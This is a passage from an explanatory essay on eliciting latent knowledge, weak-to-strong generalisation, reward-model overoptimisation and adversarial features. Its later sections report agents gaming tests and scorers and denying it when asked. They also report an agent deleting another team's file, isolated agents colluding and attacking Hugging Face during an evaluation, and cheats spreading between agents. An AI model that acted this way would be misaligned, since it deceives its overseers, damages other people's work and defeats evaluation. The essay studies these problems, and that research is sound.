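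Better data helps only up to a point. Someone could tamper with the camera to fool other viewers, then supply the correct label. Training on such examples would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that simulates a very thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could invent, would still match the labels. It would fail only on tricks that no person understands, which nobody can label.

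Christiano and colleagues also look for statistical signs of simulation. Suppose a harmless-looking feature of some plans raises the chance of camera tampering to 49 per cent, while the vault stops the thief 1 per cent of the time. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. People who don't know what the feature does consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations. A human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25 per cent of cases and a safe diamond in another 25 per cent, but both together in only 0.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent if the two were unrelated. The direct translator doesn't produce this pattern, so training could penalise it. However, a reporter could simulate the person and then adjust its answers until the pattern disappeared.

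In early 2022 the researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, invited other solutions and received 197. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and describes a counterexample to each. One family would penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera, slightly faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames of the video, the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing in the room has changed since the previous attempt. But the penalty has to judge how much the world has changed from the predictor's internal state, which can be misleading. If the predictor stored facts as sentences, adding the word "not" would barely alter its state but would reverse the fact, so the direct translator's answers would change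 abruptly too.

These counterexamples describe networks that could exist. The contest's organisers wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they could think of any plausible way for it to fail. We can't learn from their arguments how often ordinary training produces a human simulator.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Testing this experimentally requires a supervisor less capable than the model, and correct answers to compare the results with. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model, the teacher, in place of the human supervisor. They first trained the teacher on correct labels for a task. The teacher then labelled new examples, and a much larger model, the student, trained on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and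 used its score as the ceiling for how well the large model could do.

They measured success by the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closed:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

In one experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 56.6 per cent of the test photographs correctly. A newer vision model reached 74.9 per cent when trained on correct labels and 64.2 per cent when trained on AlexNet's labels. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore beat its teacher by 7.6 points, which is about 42 per cent of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the model trained on correct labels.

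A student that copied AlexNet perfectly would have scored 56.6 per cent, no better than AlexNet itself. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the language experiments with open models, points out that a student can outperform its teacher in this way only if it is not too good at lowering its loss on the teacher's labels.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of ten million. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as science, ethics and common sense. The chess task was to find the best move in a puzzle, and the reward-modelling task was to predict which of several ChatGPT responses people preferred.

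| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | An added confidence term, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
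| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the responses, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The confidence term mixes the teacher's label with the student's own current answer:

training target = (1 − *α*) × teacher's probability + *α* × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the teacher gives a false statement a 70 per cent chance of being true, while the student leans toward "false". Ordinary training pushes the student toward 70 per cent. The alternative is to mix in the student's own answer, counted as 0 per cent, with weight *α*. With *α* at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target falls to 17.5 per cent. OpenAI reports that a GPT-4 student trained this way by a GPT-2-level teacher usually performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

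The improvement is large, but the confidence term helped only because the student's own predictions were mostly right. It would reinforce wrong predictions just as strongly. It also changes the training objective, so its success is not evidence that fitting a faulty teacher leads to the truth. EleutherAI tested an 8-billion-parameter student on 21 language datasets and found clear gains over the teacher, but only weak evidence that the confidence term added to them.

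Ordinary training is the better test of the two readings, and its results are mixed. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had copied some of the mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. On a simple empiricist reading, they should have copied more, because they had more capacity to learn them.

EleutherAI's explanation is that the labels are better evidence for the teacher's rules of thumb than for the truth, but pretraining has given the student a strong prior toward the truth. Enough labels can outweigh that prior, just as enough casual passages outweighed the extra bits needed to describe the popular belief about Mercury. If the teacher is wrong about one yes-or-no question in ten, and specifying its mistakes exactly takes another 1,000 bits, the labels outweigh the prior after about 2,100 questions. Until then,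 the student can resist the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues make the same point about unlimited data, where simply fitting the labels should yield a perfect imitation of the teacher and a recovered gap of zero.

### Why the student does better

Since then, researchers have proposed several explanations for why the student doesn't copy its teacher. They differ on what would happen if training continued to convergence, the point where the loss can't fall any further.

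The simplest explanation is early stopping. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. When Burns and colleagues stopped training at the best moment, which they chose using correct answers that a real supervisor wouldn't have, the recovered gap grew by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) describes a mathematical version by Medvedev and colleagues, in which a student trained for a limited time learns the teacher's signal before it fully absorbs the errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long. On this account, a student trained to convergence copies the errors and loses its advantage.

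Regularisation, which penalises large parameters, can have a more lasting effect. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a teacher and a student that both predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Too small a penalty lets the teacher fit random noise in its training labels, and too large a penalty suppresses real patterns. In their setting, the best penalty for the teacher is:

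noise variance × number of weights / number of labelled examples

With 1,000 weights, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty is 0.5. A teacher trained with a penalty of 0.1 fits too much noise, and a student with more examples than weights can beat it if trained with a small penalty. If the teacher's penalty was 0.5 or more, a student trained with the same kind of penalty can never beat it.

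This student doesn't need to stop early, because the penalty is part of what it minimises and keeps it from matching the teacher exactly even at convergence. Without the penalty, and with more examples than weights, it would recover all the teacher's weights, errors included. Moniri and Hassani also show that a student whose penalty suits the task better can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher, and suggest that good pretraining could supply such a penalty.

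The explanation Burns and colleagues prefer also relies on pretraining. They think the student has already learned most of what the task requires, so the teacher's labels mainly indicate which task to do. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, prove that weak feedback can draw out a model's latent knowledge in this way. The AlexNet experiment also fits this explanation, since the vision model had learned from photographs without category labels.

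Burns and colleagues found further support in their student models' representations. On some of the language tasks, they used correct labels to train a simple linear classifier on a large model's representations, and it was right 72 per cent of the time. After they trained the large model on the teacher's faulty labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78 per cent. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. Training on partly wrong answers therefore made the right answers easier to read from the student's representations, even where its outputs repeated the teacher's mistakes. This is some of the best evidence for a modest idealist reading, although the classifier still needed correct labels.

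*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how labels could draw out knowledge. In its model, a reward is the sum of several parts, each of which depends on one direction in the space of possible inputs. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a small region, and the teacher specializes in one part. Training on the teacher's outputs leads the student to the right direction within that region, using far fewer examples than searching the whole space would require.

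However, the teacher's own error limits how accurately the student can find the direction, so the proof doesn't show that the student will be more accurate than its teacher on the teacher's speciality. The main benefit is that the student keeps what it had learned about the other parts, which ordinary training on one task can erase. Moniri and Hassani analyse a similar case, in which the student learned a hard part of the task in pretraining and learns an easy part from the teacher, but they cover only one training step. Neither analysis gives a reason to expect prior knowledge to survive unlimited training on wrong labels. If the student can represent the teacher's mistakes and has enough examples of them, copying them still lowers its loss.

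The teacher's labels may also contain information that the student lacks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The students initially averaged 75.1 per cent accuracy. Their teachers, trained on correct labels for each task, averaged 79.2 per cent. After training on the teachers' labels, the students averaged 82.5 per cent. Students gained more on tasks where their original mistakes differed more from the teacher's.

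Goel and colleagues also trained a separate version of each student model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with those alone. On questions that this version got right and the teacher got wrong, the teacher-trained student was right 71.9 per cent of the time, so it had rejected many of the teacher's mistakes. On questions that the teacher got right and the separate version got wrong, the teacher-trained student was right 42.2 per cent of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute those successes to the teacher's knowledge, though some might be luck, because two training runs of the same model also disagree on some questions. The student benefited because it adopted the teacher's labels selectively. If it had matched them all, it would have scored 79.2 per cent, the same as the teacher.

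Zeinalpour and Najafi (September 2026) ask whether a student can outperform its teacher without any of these advantages. Their student has the same form and training rule as the teacher, and it is trained without early stopping or a penalty on its weights. It can still do so if the teacher labels the right number of examples.

Suppose, for example, that a model's two true weights are 3 and 0, but noise has given the teacher 3 and 1. The student trains on one example, with a first input of 1 and a second input of 0, which the teacher labels 3. Many pairs of weights fit this label, and training settles on the smallest, which is 3 and 0. The student has converged, matches its only label exactly and has the true weights. If the example had used only the second input, the student would have learned 0 and 1, which is much worse. With both examples, it learns the teacher's exact weights, 3 and 1.

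In realistic data, inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, so a limited number of examples can capture mostly signal and leave out much of the noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate the range of sample sizes large enough for the student to learn the signal but small enough for it to avoid inheriting much of the noise. When the student is larger than the teacher, its size can be the limiting factor instead, and then more examples help.

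So a student can converge without copying its teacher's errors, as long as the examples leave some of the teacher's behaviour undetermined. Zeinalpour and Najafi's proofs concern simple linear models, but they cite a large study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) that found a similar pattern in language models. Beyond a certain point, the student's advantage shrank toward zero as it received more labels from the teacher.

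### When the mistakes follow a pattern

Small models make their own kinds of mistakes, which may be unusually hard for a large model to imitate, so Burns and colleagues also tested errors they had designed. In one test, they built teachers that could use only some of the coordinates of a model's internal representations of science questions. The student could use all the coordinates, so it could reproduce any teacher's answers exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than its teacher.

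They then made equally inaccurate labels with random mistakes, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random mistakes to the labels of a teacher limited to 300 coordinates, the student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy. It had removed the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones, as one would expect if training finds whatever pattern the labels contain.

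Training whole language models gave a similar result. When all the wrong labels were on the longest questions, the student learned to copy them much faster than it copied a small model's mistakes. When the same number of wrong labels were placed at random, the student's accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

The most extreme test added a sentence to every question giving the teacher's opinion of whether the answer was correct, so the model could imitate the teacher just by reading that sentence. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. With the confidence term, it fell from around 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

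People's mistakes are probably closer to these designed errors than to a small model's. Pretraining on human writing gives a model a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong, but almost none at predicting the mistakes of a particular small network. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their main results may therefore be too optimistic. They also note that the students had probably seen many of the tasks in pretraining, with answers from capable people, which would make good performance easier to elicit.

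Supervisors can also be reliable on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues' first proposal was to train only on questions that people can answer confidently, and hope that honest answers carry over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this in chess. They trained models on correct solutions to puzzles with difficulty ratings below a cut-off, which they varied between 800 and 1300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. The labels contained no errors, so the models did poorly on these puzzles because their training didn't carry over, not because they were imitating a mistaken teacher.

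### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to label training data and grade answers. If different models made unrelated mistakes, combining several of them would cancel many of the errors. Goel and colleagues tested how far this is true with a measure of similarity that allows for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

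Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when each samples its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that two unrelated models, as accurate as these two, would give the same answer. Suppose each model assigns the right answer a probability of 70 per cent on average, and every question has three wrong options. Unrelated models would both be right 49 per cent of the time and agree on the same wrong option 3 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is 52 per cent. If the two models agree 76 per cent of the time, their similarity is 0.5.

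Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 open models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. The trend was stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

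The representations of larger models also grow more alike in some respects, which an idealist might attribute to the models approaching the truth. Accurate models do agree more because they are right more often, but the similarity measure corrects for that, and the remaining similarity suggests that they are also converging on some of the same errors. Faulty answer keys might explain part of this, since capable models could all choose the right answer where the key is wrong. They probably don't explain all of it, because the trend appeared in every subject category of both question sets.

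More capable models still make fewer mistakes. But the mistakes that remain limit what pooling models' answers can achieve, because a vote can't remove an error all the models make. Teachers and students that make similar mistakes also have less to learn from each other, if the pattern Goel and colleagues found in their 12 pairs holds more widely. They caution that they have shown only a correlation, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

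Similar mistakes also affect how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others' written answers to more than 8,000 questions, without giving the judges an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 per cent against 41. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

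## What happens when a reward stands in for what people want

A judge that overrates certain wrong answers does limited harm while developers use its scores only to compare models. If they use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, training makes the overrated answers more common. More of this training brings a model closer to what the score is meant to measure only if the highest-scoring answers are also the ones people want.

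### From comparisons to a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, which is usually a language model altered to output a single number. Developers look for scores that predict which of two responses raters choose, normally with the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50 per cent probability that a rater prefers A. If four raters in five prefer A, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln 4, or about 1.39.

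Developers train a reward model by minimising cross-entropy on the raters' choices, so it fits its raters much as a pretrained model fits its writers. If 80 per cent of the raters share the popular belief about Mercury, the reward model scores "year" 1.39 higher than "day".

Next, training adjusts the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as:

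average score − *λ* × KL divergence from the starting model

The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the known solution, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/*λ*) and then rescales. Because the error is popular among the writers, the Mercury model starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "year". With *λ* at 1, the reward, which reflects the same error among the raters, multiplies these odds by another 4, so "year" rises from 80 to 94 per cent. Halving *λ* raises it to 98 per cent.

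If 80 per cent of the raters had known the truth instead, the same training would have made the odds even with *λ* at 1, and given "day" a probability of 80 per cent with *λ* at one half. Penalised reinforcement learning therefore has a target distribution, which is the starting model's distribution reweighted by the raters' preferences. An empiricist can describe it without mentioning the truth. As the penalty shrinks to zero, all the probability moves to the response that the reward model scores highest, even if that score is a mistake.

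### A score that rises while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how much damage such mistakes do as optimisation continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on most of those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check the results.

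They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-*n* sampling doesn't change the model's parameters, but the responses it keeps follow a different distribution from the model's usual output. The KL divergence between the two distributions is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold scores:

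best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The constant *α* reflects the early gains and *β* the later losses. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) = 2, where it has risen by 1 unit. The divergence there is 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 responses. Choosing from 60,000 responses would raise the gold score by only 0.66, hardly more than the 0.64 from choosing among four. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1).

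Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after trying at most 1,000 responses per prompt, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy goes on rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. Optimising for a proxy with a systematic error like this can lower the gold score. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise with the same bell-shaped spread, the gold score would keep rising, half as fast as the proxy score.

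Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty for drifting, so the penalty had an effect like stopping the training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also thought that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that could.

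### How much optimisation the ratings can support

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality.

But an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the responses are still ranked correctly, so picking the highest-scoring response from any number of them does no harm. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions under which true quality improves steadily, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. The outcome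 depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimisation selects.

Aouad and colleagues ask how far a given amount of feedback justifies moving away from the starting model. They treat the true quality of responses as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and prove a limit on the average improvement:

improvement ≤ *σ* × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*m*))

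Here *K* is the KL divergence from the starting model, and *m* is the number of comparisons relevant to a typical prompt. With 10,000 relevant comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9, so the limit stops rising at 4.5 standard deviations, when the divergence reaches about 10. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise it only to 5.4 standard deviations.

Their experiments fit this pattern. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The trend held when they added random noise that changed a third of the labels, as expected if the errors tend to cancel.

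More feedback brings a model closer to the simulated truth, but with steeply diminishing returns. Collecting fresh ratings during training also helps. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add *βd* ln *k* to the gold score. By that formula, going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar conclusions from later work by Wolf and colleagues, in which repeated retraining slowed the decline but helped less each time.

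### When a checker decides

Some tasks don't need a reward model. For example, the proof checker Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions and established results, so making a proof longer or more confident in tone doesn't help it pass.

Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some theorem once in a thousand attempts. The checker gives a valid proof a reward of 1 and anything else 0, and *λ* is 0.1. The best model, calculated with the same formula that gave a stronger belief about Mercury, produces a valid proof in about 96 per cent of attempts. The same optimisation leads to the right answer here because the reward matches the aim.

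Training of this kind can help a model surpass its human sources. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the announcement of a proof in Lean. No mathematician had written a valid proof, so the model could not have reproduced one from its training text. Pretraining on human mathematics contributed alongside reinforcement learning, because it makes a useful attempt likely in the first place. But a model that could only match the distribution of existing proofs would have had little chance of finding this one.

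A proof checker can reward only proofs that the model sometimes produces. If the model found a valid proof once in a trillion attempts, it would almost never receive a reward, and it would have to improve on easier theorems first. The checker also verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If somebody translates a conjecture into Lean incorrectly, a proof of the mistranslation earns full reward, so people still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the conjecture they meant.

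Software tests guarantee much less than proof checkers, because they usually run a program on a limited number of inputs. A program that stores the expected outputs can pass them all. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "reward hacking" when training converges on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

### Cheating by current agents

The problem is most visible in agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up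 space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8), so the order of the leading models is uncertain. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Capable agents evidently don't have to cheat often, and developers' choices seem to matter a great deal.

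A low rate of cheating may not carry over to harder work, though. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never took the shortcuts on standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that post-training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is within reach. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut the average rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or nearly nine-tenths, without making the agents less successful. In 72 per cent of cheating cases, the model gave an explicit rationale for the exploit in its written reasoning, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving.

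Models have also cheated at high rates on cybersecurity tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models in 2026, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 security tasks. They passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 26.1 per cent of the time without cheating. Using the pass rate to measure skill would have overestimated these models by more than half.

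The best-known incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the independent evaluator METR and a contractor from Redwood Research reported on the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

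We would expect agents to develop an aim like that if training had rewarded them for whatever raised their scores. The incident doesn't establish that such training was the cause, because it happened in an evaluation and the investigators inferred motives from records of what the agents wrote and did.

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. A developer who catches a cheat and gives it a low score therefore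 may not stop it from spreading.

### What an instruction is evidence of

Developers don't intend their models to raise scores for their own sake. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The Spec's foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models also need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

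The Spec thus treats an instruction as imperfect evidence of an aim, and the idealist reading treats training data the same way. But the Spec sets out what OpenAI wants and does not report findings about what training produces.

Two weeks later, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a much bleaker account in lectures in Toronto, saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Part of the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano also said that models already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

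Both accounts could be right, because the Spec describes the intended target and Christiano describes what training measures. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program pass its tests without editing them. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, secretly editing them earns as much reward as repairing the program. The user's instruction is clear, but it affects training only if the grader penalises breaking it. If editing the tests is also easier than repairing the program, training will tend to favour editing.

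Instructions can reduce cheating by current models. Kouremetis found that telling models not to cheat, with detailed prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight of the 22 models still cheated under the strictest wording, and four cheated more when told not to. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that agents sometimes break such instructions while referring to them in their reasoning. At least in those cases, the model had not simply missed what the user wanted.

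Better grading should narrow the gap between the reward and what people want. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. Nobody has yet built such a system, and the wide range of current cheating rates neither confirms nor refutes his forecast.

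The examples in the Spec also matter if developers use them in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, which several considerations support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The training levels of the video-game agent that ran to the right instead of to the coin had the same fault.

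### Whether people want one thing

The experiments on over-optimisation give every response a single true score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, without actually grasping it. Taking that score from one gold model also leaves out disagreement between raters.

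Suppose raters choose a brief answer over a detailed one 60 per cent of the time. Every rater might slightly prefer brevity but choose inconsistently, or 60 per cent of them might always want brevity and the rest always want detail. In both cases, the best-fitting reward model scores the brief answer 0.41 points higher, and strong optimisation makes the language model brief every time. This gives everyone what they prefer if the raters were merely inconsistent, but gives 40 per cent of them what they don't want if they had firm but different tastes. The Bradley–Terry formula treats all disagreement as noise, and only asking the same people again would show how much of it is noise and how much reflects different tastes.

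Sometimes no set of scores fits the raters at all. Imagine three equal groups ranking answers A, B and C:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| Three | C | A | B |

If two-thirds of raters prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, the best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Adding more raters from the same groups would not help, because the majority's preferences form a cycle in which no answer is preferred to both of the others.

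Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose a message to patients about their illness includes a joke. If 60 per cent of them mildly enjoy it, gaining 1 point each, and the other 40 per cent find it distressing, losing 5 points each, the joke leaves patients 1.4 points worse off on average, but the message with the joke still wins most comparisons. Whether the ideal response includes the joke depends on whether the developer should count votes or add up benefits and harms, and the raters' choices don't determine which.

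Some of this disagreement goes away if the target can vary by user. A person who asks for a short answer has shown which group they belong to, so a model that follows the request doesn't have to average their tastes with anyone else's. This is a good reason to give instructions the weight that the Model Spec gives them. Varying the target doesn't help when people's wishes conflict, as when a user asks for something that would harm a stranger.

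The Spec uses an order of authority to handle some of those conflicts. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers who build products on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct them within the limits set by both. This order gives training a more definite target than the raters' choices could, but OpenAI had to decide whose wishes take priority.

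## When a model infers a hidden cause that nobody intended

Raters and instructions convey a target that somebody chose. But training examples can also have something in common that nobody meant to teach, and a model sometimes learns it and acts on it in situations the examples didn't cover. In those cases the model goes beyond its data, as an idealist would expect, but it has learned an unintended pattern rather than an ideal.

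### Patterns that people cannot see

Changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a dog as a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers fooled by such adversarial examples were responding to real features of the data. Many researchers had treated the examples as flukes of high-dimensional data or of a limited training sample.

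They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two categories, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

average of (label × feature) > 0

A feature is robust if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each image. The shape of a dog's ears is plausibly a robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that photographs also contain useful features that are not robust, which predict the label well until an adversary makes small changes to the image.

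To find out, they picked a new category for each training photograph, altered the photograph just enough for an ordinary classifier to assign it to that category, and relabelled it to match. For example, they might change a photograph of a dog imperceptibly and label it "cat", so to a person the new training set looked full of mistakes. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

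| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each category always moved to the same other one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last training set, for example, every dog-shaped picture might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from shapes would label new pictures of dogs as cats and score close to zero. The network trained on this set scored 43.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, so it must have relied heavily on the invisible patterns.

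If training only fits data, we would expect a classifier to use any pattern that improves its accuracy, whether or not people can see it. We couldn't predict which pattern from that alone, because the rule "dog shapes are cats" also fitted the altered photographs, though it would have failed on ordinary ones. An idealist can fairly point out that the network learned something true from labels that looked false, but the rule it learned was not what anyone means by a dog.

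Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs. The designs that learned the most from these photographs also most often misread images altered to deceive a different network. Separate networks had evidently picked up similar invisible patterns from the data.

Those patterns may still depend on the training method. Bogen and Woodward expected a real phenomenon to show up under different procedures, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, then trained networks on each in four ways, three of which used no labels. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on ordinary photographs. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust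 ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are mostly shortcuts that suit one way of training.

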